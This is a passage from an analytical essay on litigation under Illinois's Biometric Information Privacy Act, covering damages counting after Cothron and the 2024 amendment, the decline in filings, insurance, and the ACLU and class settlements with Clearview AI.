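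In March 2026, the Seventh Circuit denied Amazon a rehearing in *Svoboda v. Amazon.com* (2026) and added a sentence saying that the trial judge could set damages for the whole class, for example at a common amount per scan. That example may matter less now that a federal appeals court has applied the legislature's 2024 limit on damages to older cases, a ruling described in Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). Amazon said it would ask the US Supreme Court to review the class certification, according to *Amazon Pledges To Seek High Court Review Of Class Certification* (Mealey's, 2026).

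### Arbitration clauses and mass arbitration

A company can often avoid a class action by adding an arbitration clause to its terms of service or employment contracts. The customer or worker agrees to take any dispute to a private arbitrator and gives up the right to join a class. The US Supreme Court has upheld such clauses for both consumers and workers. Most people with a BIPA claim would not pursue it alone, given what it cost to analyse Amazon's software.

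Plaintiffs' lawyers responded with mass arbitration. They recruit clients online and file thousands of nearly identical individual claims at once. The company usually has to pay fees on each claim, whatever its merits. If the fees are $2,000 per claim, 5,000 claims cost the company $10 million before an arbitrator considers any of them.

Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm that defends companies in these cases, says that BIPA claims had become common in mass arbitration by 2025. It complains that arbitration fees push companies to settle even flawed claims. The criticism is fair, but the companies wrote the clauses that require a separate proceeding for each person.

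Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after facing tens of thousands of individual cases. On 14 August 2026 it brought the clause back and barred class actions, Bensinger (2026) reports in *Amazon reinstates binding arbitration, bars class-action lawsuits*. The change took effect the same day, and customers accept it by continuing to use Amazon's services. Amazon says arbitration is fast and cheap for customers, who can still go to small claims court.

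BIPA requires a written release before a company scans a face, but a customer can give up the right to join a class action over the scan without signing anything, by continuing to shop. An employer can include an arbitration clause in the same paperwork as the fingerprint release. Workers with a union contract may also lose access to the courts, because the Illinois Supreme Court held in Walton v. Roosevelt University (2023) that federal labour law requires them to bring these claims through the procedure in their contract.

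Arbitration clauses stop many customers and workers from bringing class actions. These clauses don't usually bind people who never accepted any terms, such as someone whose face appears in a friend's photograph, so those people can still bring them, as Clayton Zellmer did.

### Why so many suits were about time clocks

Legislators passed BIPA because they were worried about a new technology, but most people who sued under it did so over time clocks. Critics see this as a sign that the lawsuits failed to address the concern behind the law. Danielle Kays, a lawyer who defends companies, told Meisel that the vast majority of cases involve no hacking, theft or sale of data. She would let a company fix a violation once somebody points it out. Cases about face recognition databases, which are much closer to what people fear from AI, made up only 17% of Harger's consumer cases, or about 21 of all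 677 filings.

The criticism is too strong, because legislators clearly had fingerprints and workplaces in mind. Pay By Touch was a fingerprint company, and the Act's definition of a written release mentions employees. Some workplace cases also closely resemble what happened with Pay By Touch. Of the 240 manufacturing cases that Fensom and colleagues counted, 100 were against computer equipment companies, mostly suppliers of biometric technology. If a supplier that stores fingerprints for many employers fails or sells its database, it creates much the same risk as Pay By Touch did.

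Counting lawsuits also exaggerates the importance of time clocks, because consumer classes can be far larger than classes of workers. The case against the fast-food chain White Castle could have covered about 9,500 current and former workers. The Apple case could cover up to 6.5 million people, about 684 times as many.

Defenders of the law say people sued mostly where consent was weakest. Fensom and colleagues suggest that workers may sue more often because they have fewer ways to opt out than consumers do. The law firm Stephan Zouras, which represented the White Castle manager, told Meisel that companies trample on privacy rights "as a condition of employment".

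This describes the workplace well, but it doesn't explain the pattern of lawsuits. Consent is weakest when nobody asks for it, as with strangers in a face database, yet few suits concern such people. Harger's consumer cases included slightly more about virtual try-on tools, which shoppers choose to use, than about face recognition databases.

Ease of proof is a better explanation. A fingerprint is plainly a biometric identifier, the employer has a list of everyone who used the time clock, and the scans took place at a known address in Illinois. A lawyer who sues over a time clock therefore avoids most of the arguments that Samsung, Meta and Amazon raised.

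These lawsuits also can do little to strengthen workers' consent. Workers may receive money and a clearer notice, but an employer that loses can still require everyone to sign a release.

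## How damages are counted, and what happened when the count changed

Three numbers determine what a company risks by scanning people without a release:

exposure = people × violations per person × $1,000 or $5,000

Total damages are the number of people affected, multiplied by the number of violations per person and the amount owed per violation. The number of people usually comes from a payroll or customer list, and the amount is $1,000 per violation unless the company acted intentionally or recklessly. For fifteen years it was unclear how to count violations, and the counting method could change the total more than a thousandfold.

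### Three cases worked through

| Case | How violations are counted | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers v. BNSF | One per driver | 45,600 × 1 × $5,000 | $228 million |
| Rogers v. BNSF | One per finger registered | 45,600 × 3 × $5,000 | $684 million |
| Rogers v. BNSF | One per scan | 1,171,608 × $5,000 | $5.86 billion |
| Cothron v. White Castle | One per worker | 9,500 × 1 × $1,000 or $5,000 | $9.5 or $47.5 million |
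| Cothron v. White Castle | One per scan | White Castle's estimate | Over $17 billion |
| Doe v. Apple | One per person | 6.5 million × 1 × $1,000 or $5,000 | $6.5 or $32.5 billion |

BNSF required truck drivers to scan their fingers to enter and leave its Illinois rail yards. At the 2022 trial, the jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver, and Judge Kennelly multiplied that number by $5,000 to reach an award of $228 million. Lewis Brisbois' *Federal Court Vacates $228 Million Award Entered In First BIPA Trial* (2023) describes two larger counts that the drivers' lawyers proposed. Kennelly threw out the award in June 2023 and ordered a new trial on damages. BNSF then settled for $75 million, about $1,645 a driver before lawyers' fees.

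White Castle's workers scanned a finger to open their pay stubs and the restaurant's computers. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), the company gave the Illinois Supreme Court an estimate of $17 billion in damages. That is nearly $1.8 million a worker, or about 1,800 violations each at the lower rate. This number of scans is plausible, because Justice David Overstreet calculated that someone who logged on every working day and opened a pay stub every week would scan about 1,500 times in five years.

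White Castle settled for $9,394,440, or $968 for each of 9,705 workers before lawyers' fees (*Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for and Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Approval*, 2024). That is slightly less than the damages for one negligent violation. The two sides signed in April 2024, when each scan still counted as a separate violation, and the workers' lawyers accepted about 1/1,800 of what the company itself had estimated it could owe. A federal judge gave final approval on 1 August (Wood, 2024, *$9M White Castle Fingerprint BIPA Deal Clears Final Approval*). The legislature's limit on damages became law the next day.

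The gap is not very surprising, because a hamburger chain can't pay $17 billion and a judge could have reduced the award. The petrol station chain Speedway later agreed to pay $12.1 million over the scans of 7,700 workers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025). That is about $1,570 per worker, at a time when judges still disagreed about whether the old count applied to cases like Speedway's. Three settlements are not a representative sample, but in all three the amount per person was much closer to the damages for one violation than to the damages for a thousand.

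In the Apple figures, which come from Beecher Local, one violation for each of 6.5 million people is enough to put billions of dollars at stake, so the figures don't depend on a disputed count of scans. Counting by person keeps damages low enough for companies to survive most workplace cases, but it helps much less when a company's product has millions of users.

### Five years to sue, and a claim for every scan

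Two Illinois Supreme Court rulings in February 2023 had raised the possible damages. Tims v. Black Horse Carriers set a five-year limit for suing, while a lower court had allowed only one year for some claims, including unlawful disclosure. A worker who scans a finger four times a day does so about 1,000 times a year, so the longer limit alone could multiply the number of scans in a case by five.

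Cothron followed about two weeks later and also began as a dispute over time limits. White Castle was already scanning Latrina Cothron's fingerprints when BIPA took effect in 2008, but it didn't ask for her consent until 2018, the year she sued. The company argued that a claim arises only once, at the first scan after the law took effect, so she had sued years too late. Cothron replied that each scan without consent gave her a new claim, so she could still sue over the recent ones.

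Four of the seven justices agreed with her, for these reasons:

- A fingerprint system has to capture the finger again at every use, or it would have nothing to compare with the stored print.
- The Act says a company may not collect data "unless it first" gives notice and gets a release. The word "first" describes when the company must ask, and doesn't limit the rule to the first scan.
- A notice must state how long the company will be collecting the data, so legislators expected collection to happen more than once.

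The three dissenters, led by Overstreet, answered that a company can't obtain a fingerprint it already has, and that a worker who loses control of a print at the first scan loses nothing more at later ones. They also found it strange that a company that deliberately sold a worker's fingerprint might owe $5,000, while an employer that used the same print for computer logins could owe hundreds or thousands of times as much. And they argued that workers would have a reason to wait before suing, because every extra scan would add to the damages.

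The majority's reading of "capture" is reasonable, but the dissenters were right that it measures harm badly. The danger from a stored fingerprint depends on how long a company keeps it and how securely. The Seventh Circuit had suggested that repeated collection might increase the risk of misuse, but that added risk could hardly justify another $1,000 every time someone scans a finger to check a pay stub.

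The majority accepted that the consequences might be harsh and asked the legislature to look at them. In a remark that later proved very important, it added that damages appeared to be discretionary, because the Act says a winner "may recover" them, and that nothing in the Act suggested legislators wanted to allow "the financial destruction of a business".

That remark undid the BNSF award. Kennelly had believed the Act required him to award $5,000 for each violation, but after Cothron he decided that the amount was discretionary and that a jury should set it. He also refused to let the drivers ask the new jury for damages per scan, because their lawyers had not disclosed that calculation in time. Kelley Drye's *Waters No Less Rocky After Landmark BIPA Settlement* points out that the award would have been far larger under Cothron's way of counting. Kennelly's refusal protected BNSF from that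 larger award at the retrial, though the drivers could still have challenged the ruling on appeal.

Discretion over damages protects companies from ruin but makes the law hard to predict, because the justices didn't explain how to calculate an award. They told judges and juries only that it should compensate people and deter future violations without destroying the company.

### The 2024 amendment

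The legislature responded with an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024. Under the amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric identifier from the same person by the same method commits one violation, and the person can recover at most once. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosure.

The new wording still leaves room to argue about how many claims one person can bring. A driver who registered three fingers could argue that each is a separate identifier. A worker could also claim once for the collection of a fingerprint and once for its disclosure to the clock's supplier. White Castle had assumed two such claims per worker when it calculated that, even without per-scan counting, it might owe between $19 million and $95 million.

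Legislators did not say whether the limit applied to lawsuits already filed, and federal trial judges gave conflicting answers, according to Law360's *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (2026). In one of those lawsuits, Clay v. Union Pacific, a truck driver named Reginald Clay said the railway had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At the higher rate, he could ask for $7.5 million under the old count and $5,000 under the new one.

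The Seventh Circuit ruled on 1 April 2026 that the limit applies to pending cases. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026), in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, and Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) describe the judges' reasoning:

1. When an Illinois amendment is silent about pending cases, the answer depends on what kind of change it makes. A substantive change, which alters people's rights and duties, applies only to the future. A procedural change also applies to pending cases, and changes to remedies count as procedural.
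2. The legislature amended section 20, which deals with damages, and left the companies' duties in section 15 alone.
3. The new text says how much a person can recover. It doesn't change what a company may do.
4. Damages were already discretionary, so plaintiffs had no guaranteed sum for the amendment to take away.
5. Cothron decided when a claim arises under section 15. It didn't decide what counts as a violation when a court calculates damages under section 20.

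The last step is the hardest to accept. The majority in Cothron wrote that "violations occur with every scan or transmission", and discussed the $17 billion estimate on the assumption that damages could follow from that count. The amendment's statement that the company "has committed a single violation" also seems to change more than the remedy. The fourth step is much stronger because it relies on what the Illinois justices said about discretion.

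The fifth step still leaves workers more time to sue. If each scan still creates a new claim, each one also starts a new five-year period. A worker in Cothron's position could then sue ten years after the scanning began and recover once for the same kind of scan, whereas she would have recovered nothing if the dissenters had won.

### Whether state courts agree

As with the Samsung ruling, state judges don't have to follow the Seventh Circuit. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* notes that the Illinois Supreme Court could settle whether the amendment is retroactive in a different case. No Illinois appellate court seems to have decided this yet, so per-scan damages may still be possible in older cases in state court.

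Companies may also find it harder to get into federal court. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* (2026) warns that federal judges may have to reconsider whether they can hear some of these lawsuits. A class of 200 workers with 1,000 scans each used to put at least $200 million at stake. With only one violation counted per worker, the same class puts at most $1 million at stake, below the $5 million threshold for moving a case to federal court. Small employers gained most from the lower damages, but they are also the most likely to end up in state court, where judges are not bound by Clay.

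### Why filings fell

The amendment offers something close to a natural experiment, in which an outside change lets researchers compare behaviour before and after. Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies, counts new BIPA class actions in state and federal courts each year. Legal Newsline (2026) reports its figures:

| Year | New BIPA class actions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 362 | |
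| 2023 | 417 | +15% |
| 2024 | 427 | +2% |
| 2025 | 150 | −65% |

Legal Newsline reports that lawsuits fell by nearly 185% from 2024 to 2025, but a count cannot fall by more than 100%. The figure seems to come from dividing the drop of 277 by the 150 lawsuits of 2025. Dividing it by the 427 lawsuits of 2024 gives a fall of about 65%. A separate count also shows a large fall, with new complaints down 59% since the amendment, according to an article summarised in Lewis Brisbois' *Mary Smigielski Speaks With Lexology For Article About Decline In BIPA Lawsuits* (2025).

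Reports of growing litigation mostly describe an earlier period. The federal cases that Fensom and colleagues counted end in September 2024, a month after the amendment. Sidley said in 2026 that people still file claims frequently. This is consistent with the fall in filings, because 150 a year is nearly three a week and more than twice the number in 2017.

Duane Morris credits the amendment with much of the decline. This is plausible, because fewer lawyers will take on a claim that is worth less. But there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the amendment, and at least four other causes could have contributed.

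One possible explanation is that many employers' violations had become too old to sue over. Under the five-year limit, a company that introduced a proper release in 2019, after Rosenbach, would have been mostly safe from new lawsuits by the end of 2024. White Castle introduced its consent form in October 2018, and its settlement covers only people who used the scanner before signing one. If many employers introduced forms around then, lawsuits would have fallen in 2025 even if the legislature had done nothing.

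Timing could also exaggerate the fall. The legislature passed the bill in May 2024, more than two months before it took effect. Lawyers with a case ready had a strong incentive to file quickly and argue later that the old count applied, which would have moved some lawsuits from 2025 into 2024.

Lawyers may also have moved, as Duane Morris writes, towards "potentially more lucrative statutory schemes". Lawsuits over website tracking are a likely example, since California's wiretapping law allows $5,000 for each violation. The amendment partly caused this shift by making BIPA less lucrative, but lawyers might have moved into a growing field anyway. Some claims may also have gone to private arbitration, which a count of court filings does not include.

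Cothron provides a rough check because it changed the count in the opposite direction. BIPA filings in Illinois state courts rose 65% in the two months after the ruling, according to a news report that Overstreet cites. For 2023 as a whole, though, Duane Morris found an increase of only 15%. If multiplying the theoretical damages by hundreds had such a small effect, it would be odd for reversing the change to cut lawsuits by two-thirds.

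This is partly because an Illinois appellate court had already decided in 2021 that every scan counted, so lawyers could hope for such damages before Cothron. Even so, the amendment probably explains much of the fall in lawsuits, but not all of it. Separate counts of lawsuits by workers and by consumers would help settle this. If lower damages were the main cause, lawsuits against small employers should have fallen much more than lawsuits over products with millions of users.

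### How much is enough to deter

A release costs very little compared with any of these sums. Suppose an employer has 100 workers and a fingerprint clock, and that it would pay $5,000 for a lawyer to write the documents and for staff time to collect signatures. Complying is then the cheaper choice if the chance of having to pay damages is above a certain level:

| Count and rate | Damages for 100 workers | Chance at which the form pays for itself |
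|---|---|---|
| Per person, $1,000 | $100,000 | 5% |
| Per person, $5,000 | $500,000 | 1% |
| Per scan, 1,000 scans each, $1,000 | $100 million | 0.005% |

Nobody seems to know how many Illinois employers use such clocks, so the real chance is uncertain. If there were 10,000, about 21% of them would be sued within five years at the 2024 rate, and 7.5% at the 2025 rate. Many lawsuits fail, so counting only the successful ones could bring the 2025 figure below 5%, although even a company that wins has to pay its own lawyers. The fall in filings could therefore weaken the law as much as the limit on damages does.

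The Act's early history also suggests that the chance of a lawsuit matters more than the size of the damages. The law allowed damages of $1,000 or $5,000 from the start, yet White Castle went about ten years without asking for consent. Larger damages can't influence a company that has never heard of the law or doesn't expect anyone to enforce it.

A penalty of $1,000 per worker seems about right for an employer's careless violation. A full-time worker on the Illinois minimum wage of $15 an hour earns that in less than two weeks, so the penalty would hurt most employers without closing them. White Castle argued that $9.5 million would have been enough to make it comply. The higher rate could still bankrupt an employer with thin profits, so it makes sense to reserve it for intentional or reckless conduct.

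The same amounts fit consumer products less well. A free app may earn only a few dollars a year from each user, but damages of $1,000 for each of a million users come to $1 billion. Apple could pay $6.5 billion out of its profits, but a start-up with the same number of users couldn't. A judge's discretion is more useful in these cases than in a typical dispute over a time clock.

Before the amendment, the Seventh Circuit pointed out that counting by person gives a company less reason to stop once it has scanned everyone without a release, because scanning them again adds nothing to the damages. The dissenters in Cothron answered that a court can order the company to stop and that each new worker adds another claim. A company that continues after a complaint also risks a finding that it acted recklessly, which multiplies the damages by five.

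Legislators could have kept more of the pressure on companies to comply by allowing one recovery per person for each year of scanning. White Castle would then have faced at most $47.5 million at the lower rate, if all 9,500 people had worked there for five years. That would have given it a reason to correct its mistake early without exposing it to billions of dollars in damages.

### Insurance

A company's insurer may pay the damages instead of the company. Ordinary business policies often cover the "publication" of material that violates somebody's privacy. In West Bend Mutual v. Krishna Schaumburg Tan (2021), a customer accused a tanning salon of giving her fingerprint to an outside supplier. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that sharing the fingerprint with one company could count as publication, and that the insurer had to defend the salon.

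Per-scan counting made such policies far riskier for insurers, and Bloomberg Law's *White Castle Ruling Shakes Up Biometric Litigation, Insurance* (2023) called Cothron "a fresh headache" for them. Many policies exclude claims under laws that restrict the collection or sharing of information, but judges have disagreed about whether this general wording excludes BIPA claims. In Citizens Insurance v. Wynndalco (2023), the Seventh Circuit found one such exclusion too ambiguous to enforce. An Illinois appellate court disagreed later that year in National Fire v. Visual Pak and let the insurer refuse to pay. Insurers can avoid this dispute in new policies by naming biometric privacy laws in the exclusion.

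Insurance makes it more likely that workers get paid when a small employer loses, but it weakens the employer's reason to comply. An exclusion has the opposite effects. Insurers that offer cover can give employers more reason to comply by asking to see their release and retention policy before setting the price.

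## What settlements paid and what they changed

BIPA trials are so rare that nearly all the money people receive under the law comes from settlements. In a typical class settlement, the company pays a fixed sum into a fund, and everyone in the class gives up the right to sue over the same conduct. The lawyers take their fee from the fund, and class members who file a claim share most of the rest. The company may also agree to change its practices, but a settlement is valid without such a promise.

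### The largest consumer funds

Some of the largest settlement funds have come from apps that process faces. *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), the Seventh Circuit's opinion on the Clearview class settlement, lists four of them. *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2025), the trial judge's order approving the settlement, compares each fund with the value of the company that paid it.

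| Company | Year | Fund | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2021 | $650 million | Under 1% |
| Google | 2022 | $100 million | About 0.01% |
| TikTok | 2022 | $92 million | Under 1% |
| Snap | 2022 | $35 million | Under 1% |
| Clearview AI | 2025, since thrown out | About $51.75 million | 23% |

Google's payment was about 0.01% of the company's value. Clearview would have given up a far larger share of its value, but only because it was a small company with a huge number of people in its database.

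Workers tend to receive more per person than consumers do. Each worker who claims in a current settlement over hand and fingerprint time clocks at ITS Technologies & Logistics can expect about $964 (Levine, 2026, *ITS Technologies BIPA Settlement*). White Castle's settlement came to almost the same amount per worker before lawyers' fees. Workplace classes are small, so a fund that an employer can afford still gives each person a meaningful sum.

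### Why $11.5 million and $506 are hard to compare

Harger studied eight consumer settlements with funds totaling just over $900 million. Each law firm received an average of $11.5 million per case, while individuals received an average of $506. She cites both figures as evidence that lawyers benefit most from the law.

A law firm's fee pays for representing the whole class, while $506 is one person's payment, so comparing the two is misleading. Suppose a company pays $50 million, one law firm takes 30%, and 100,000 people split the rest equally. The firm gets $15 million and each person gets $350. The firm's share is about 43,000 times any one claimant's, but the claimants together get more than twice as much as the firm.

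The share of the fund that goes to lawyers is a better measure. The settlements capped it at 30% on average, and at 20% for Facebook, or $130 million of the $650 million. By Harger's own figures, most of the money therefore seems to have gone to claimants, even after administrative costs.

The $506 average is also not very reliable. Individual payments ranged from $106 to $2,281. If Harger took a simple average of one figure per case, as her wording suggests, the seven cases other than the highest averaged about $250. For one case, she couldn't find the share of the class that had filed claims, so she assumed it was 9%.

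She took the 9% claim rate from a court filing that describes it as the median for BIPA settlements. The low rate points to a more serious problem than the fees. If 9% of a class claim and receive $506 each, the average across the whole class is about $46, and the other 91% give up their claims and receive nothing. A large payment per claimant can be a bad sign, because payments grow when fewer people hear about the settlement or fill in the form.

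Harger's figures cover only cases that settled in court, which in one respect makes the lawyers' business look better than it is. Many other cases were dismissed, and some of those may have earned the lawyers nothing after years of work.

### A search engine for faces

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview AI in 2017. The company built its search engine from photographs on public websites without asking the people in them. It computes a faceprint, which it calls a facial vector, from each face. A search may lead a customer to sites that reveal a stranger's name, friends, politics and religion.

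Clearview's database held about three billion images when the *New York Times* revealed its existence in January 2020, and about ten billion by October 2021. Clearview's early customers included private companies, such as the department store chain Macy's, that wanted to identify people in security footage. According to the plaintiffs, Clearview also gave access to political allies, including some members of Congress.

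Of the major BIPA cases, Clearview's is the clearest example of AI built without consent. Facebook could have asked its users for consent, but Clearview had no relationship with the people whose faces it used and mostly didn't know who they were. The newspaper story led to a series of lawsuits, which ended in two very different agreements.

### The ACLU's settlement

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other organisations sued Clearview in an Illinois court in May 2020. Some of the groups work with survivors of domestic violence and sexual assault, for whom a tool that finds a person from a photograph can be especially dangerous. The plaintiffs wanted Clearview to delete the faceprints it had taken from Illinois residents without consent and to stop taking new ones.

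Clearview argued that BIPA doesn't regulate conduct outside Illinois or cover photographs, and that the First Amendment protected its work, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in a university database of AI lawsuits. The judge let the case go ahead in August 2021, and the two sides settled the following May. The terms in the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* (2022) were as follows:

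- Clearview may not give private companies or individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, except as BIPA allows. This ban is permanent unless the law changes.
- For five years, it may not give access to any Illinois agency, including the police, or to any private company in the state.
- For the same five years, it must try to filter out photographs taken or uploaded in Illinois.
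- Illinois residents can submit a photograph of themselves, which Clearview must use to block them from search results and from future collection as best it can. Clearview had to spend $50,000 on advertising this option.
- Clearview had to delete its old facial vectors once other lawsuits no longer required it to keep them.
- It paid $250,000 for the plaintiffs' lawyers and costs, but nothing to people in the database.

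The six organisations that negotiated the nationwide ban would probably not have won it at trial. They sued under BIPA, a state law, and in the later class action both the trial judge and the appeals judges thought the law could not support a nationwide order.

In practice, a consent requirement becomes a prohibition when nobody can obtain the consent. BIPA has this effect on Clearview, though not on employers that use biometric time clocks. Clearview may serve private customers if it complies with section 15, but it would need a written release from everyone in its database, and section 15(c) would still forbid it to profit from their data.

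An ACLU lawyer said in *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* (2022) that Clearview could no longer treat people's biometric identifiers as "an unrestricted source of profit". The settlement's ban on serving private customers mainly stopped Clearview from returning to a business it had already given up. The agreement refers to a time before the company "ceased providing or selling access" to those customers.

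The deletion clause achieved even less. Clearview claimed that it was now exempt from BIPA as a government contractor, and the agreement let it recreate the deleted facial vectors on that basis. The plaintiffs acknowledged in writing that Clearview would do so or already had.

The ban also applies only to the database, so Clearview can still sell its matching algorithm to private companies, as Input's *We'll take it* points out. But the algorithm is much less useful without billions of labelled web pages to search.

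Federal agencies and police forces outside Illinois could remain Clearview customers. In July 2026, Cushing and Masnick's blog Techdirt reported that US immigration authorities still spend money on Clearview. The agreement also does not limit what the product can do for such customers. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype that could extend a face search into automated research on the person's background and associates.

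The five-year terms run out in May 2027. Unless the law changes before then, police in Illinois will be able to use Clearview again.

### A 23% stake for the people in the database

The private lawsuits took longer. A judicial panel sent eleven class actions to Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago. Together they covered almost everyone in the United States whose face had appeared online, with subclasses for Illinois, California, New York and Virginia, where state laws offered stronger claims.

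Clearview couldn't pay damages on that scale. Paying $1,000 each to 225,000 Illinois residents would have taken its entire estimated value. Some lenders also had first claim on its technology, so the class might have received nothing if a verdict bankrupted the company. Talks over a cash payment failed in 2022. In 2023 the two sides agreed that the class would instead receive a sum equal to 23% of Clearview's value.

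The class would be paid if Clearview sold shares to the public, merged or sold itself. A retired judge acting for the class could also sell the right to that payment to an investor, or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. The option to demand revenue would expire on 30 September 2027. Clearview didn't agree to any new limit on its business.

The value of one person's cheque can be worked out roughly from Coleman's order:

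1. Clearview was worth an estimated $225 million in January 2024, so 23% came to $51.75 million.
2. The lawyers would take 39.1% of that, or $20.2 million, which leaves about $31.5 million. The four people who represented the class could receive up to $1,500 each, too little to affect the result.
3. Each claimant from Illinois would get ten shares of the remainder, each claimant from the other three states five, and everybody else one.
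4. The settlement's administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. Suppose there were 100,000: 20,000 from Illinois, 30,000 from the other three states and 50,000 from the rest of the country.
5. That makes 200,000 + 150,000 + 50,000 = 400,000 shares, worth about $79 each.
6. A claimant from Illinois would receive about $788, one from California $394, and one from Texas $79.

The mix of states in step 4 is made up, and Clearview's value could have risen or fallen before anyone was paid. The number of claims affects the average payment most. If all of the country's more than 250 million adults had claimed, the average cheque would have been about 12 cents.

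The settlement administrator couldn't write to most people in Clearview's database because Clearview didn't know their names. It relied mainly on online advertisements, and estimated that these reached 70% of American adults. Even if 125,000 people filed claims, they would be fewer than one in a thousand of those adults. 1,008 people asked to be left out of the settlement, and 16 objected.

Coleman called this level of opposition "remarkably low" and counted it in the settlement's favour. This is weak evidence, because most people who saw the advertisements probably ignored them, as most visitors ignored the cookie banner on the German shopping site. A class settlement is itself an opt-out system, so people who had never agreed to Clearview's use of their faces would have given up their claims by ignoring an advertisement.

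### The objections

None of the eight original class representatives accepted the deal. According to the lead lawyers, the representatives' own lawyers had proposed other strategies, such as settling for restrictions alone, suing Clearview until it went bankrupt, or going after its customers. The lead lawyers replaced all eight representatives with four new ones who supported the settlement.

Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the settlement because it lacked restrictions, the payment was uncertain, and they thought the lawyers' 39.1% fee was far above normal. Coleman answered that judges in the region had often approved fees of 30% or more, and that the lawyers had taken on a long and risky case. One of her examples was a 38% fee, but it came from a $20 million fund. In the Facebook case, fees were capped at 20% of a much larger fund.

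The most fundamental objection to the Clearview settlement was that the class would earn more if the company grew. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that represented two objectors, argues on its case page, *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, that the settlement in effect required people to endorse the activity they had sued over. A law review article by Margaret Schaack, which the objectors quoted, described the settlement as "transforming victims into shareholders". The lawyers would also have earned more if Clearview grew, because their fee was a percentage of the class's payment.

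Another objector, whom Coleman's order identifies only as Lee, wrote, "Simply put, I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt." Lee wanted the company to stop, and a larger settlement fund would not have achieved that. Bankruptcy might not have ended the use of Clearview's technology either, because the lenders with a claim on it could have sold it to another company, much as a bankruptcy court approved the sale of Pay By Touch's fingerprints.

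Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025, and the objectors appealed. Bott (2026) reports in *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal* that the Seventh Circuit's judges voiced misgivings about the deal but pressed the objectors' lawyer to say what would be fairer, given the risk of bankruptcy.

### Why the Seventh Circuit threw the deal out

On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit vacated approval of the Coleman settlement because of how the lawyers had divided the money. Any extra money for Illinois residents reduced what other class members received. All four representatives belonged to one of the favoured state groups, and no representative or lawyer had bargained only for people from the rest of the country.

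Hamilton accepted that the Illinois claims were stronger and probably deserved more, but nobody could say whether they were worth ten times as much as the others or only four. In the worked example, changing the ratio from 10:5:1 to 4:2:1 would raise the Texan's cheque from $79 to about $166 and lower the Illinois one from $788 to about $663. Although the judges didn't call the original ratio unfair, they wanted the people who got less under it to have their own representative and lawyer, so that a judge could tell whether it was fair.

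They also called the replacement of all eight representatives a potential "red flag" and told Coleman to look into it if the parties reach another deal. She would also need to examine Clearview's revenue, because she had approved the 17% option without working out what it was worth.

The judges didn't require an injunction, a court order restricting what Clearview does. They had several reasons:

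- Only the Illinois subclass had claims under BIPA, and the ACLU's settlement already gave its members much of what an injunction could offer.
- The rest of the class relied mainly on unjust enrichment, the idea that Clearview should hand over money it had unfairly made from their faces. The usual remedy for that is money, and the objectors couldn't name a biometric class action in which a judge had granted an injunction on that ground.
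- Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model voluntarily. An injunction would therefore have required a trial, which the class might have lost and which could have used up Clearview's money.

These are good reasons not to insist on a total ban, but less convincing ones for asking for nothing. For example, the class could have tried to extend the filter for Illinois photographs, which expires in 2027. Because that part of the existing order is temporary, Coleman's view that any further order under BIPA would achieve nothing seems too strong.

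Hamilton left it to legislators to decide whether such a business should exist. This is a reasonable view of a judge's job, but it shows how little the consent rule could do for most of the class. People outside Illinois had no clear right of their own to sue Clearview for acting without asking for their consent.

The case is now back with Coleman. No new settlement seems to have become public by early December 2026, so people in the database have still received nothing almost seven years after the first lawsuit. In *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement Due To Lack Of Separate Representatives*, the defence lawyers Maatman, Ryan and Zmick tell companies that each group with conflicting interests needs its own representative and lawyer from the start. That would fix the procedure without adding any restrictions on the technology.

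Clearview is fighting a £7.5 million fine in Britain, where the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview argues in that case that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If so, deletion without permission to rebuild the database threatens Clearview far more than either American agreement did.

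### Buying peace and restricting a use

Hamilton wrote that most companies that settle "expect to buy peace". They pay so that nobody in the class can sue them again over the same events. The two Clearview agreements show how different buying peace is from restricting what a company does.

| | ACLU settlement | Class settlement, since thrown out |
|---|---|---|
| Money for people in the database | None | About $31.5 million after fees, if Clearview kept its value |
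| Lawyers' fees | $250,000 | About $20.2 million |
| Private customers | Permanent nationwide ban, with exceptions | No new limit |
| Government customers | Five-year ban in Illinois | No new limit |
| Who gave up claims | Six organisations | Nearly everyone in the database |

The ACLU's settlement changed more and took away fewer people's rights, since anyone outside the six organisations could still sue Clearview. The plaintiffs weren't asking for damages, so they could use all their bargaining power to get restrictions. But if every settlement were like this, people would get no compensation, and a company that had already stopped the worst conduct would lose very little.

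A settlement that only ends the lawsuit can still help privacy, because the company may change its product to avoid another one. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in the year a judge approved its $650 million settlement. But a company can also treat the payment as the price of the faceprints it has already used, and the people whose faces it scanned can't stop it from paying.

### Whether it matters who gets the money

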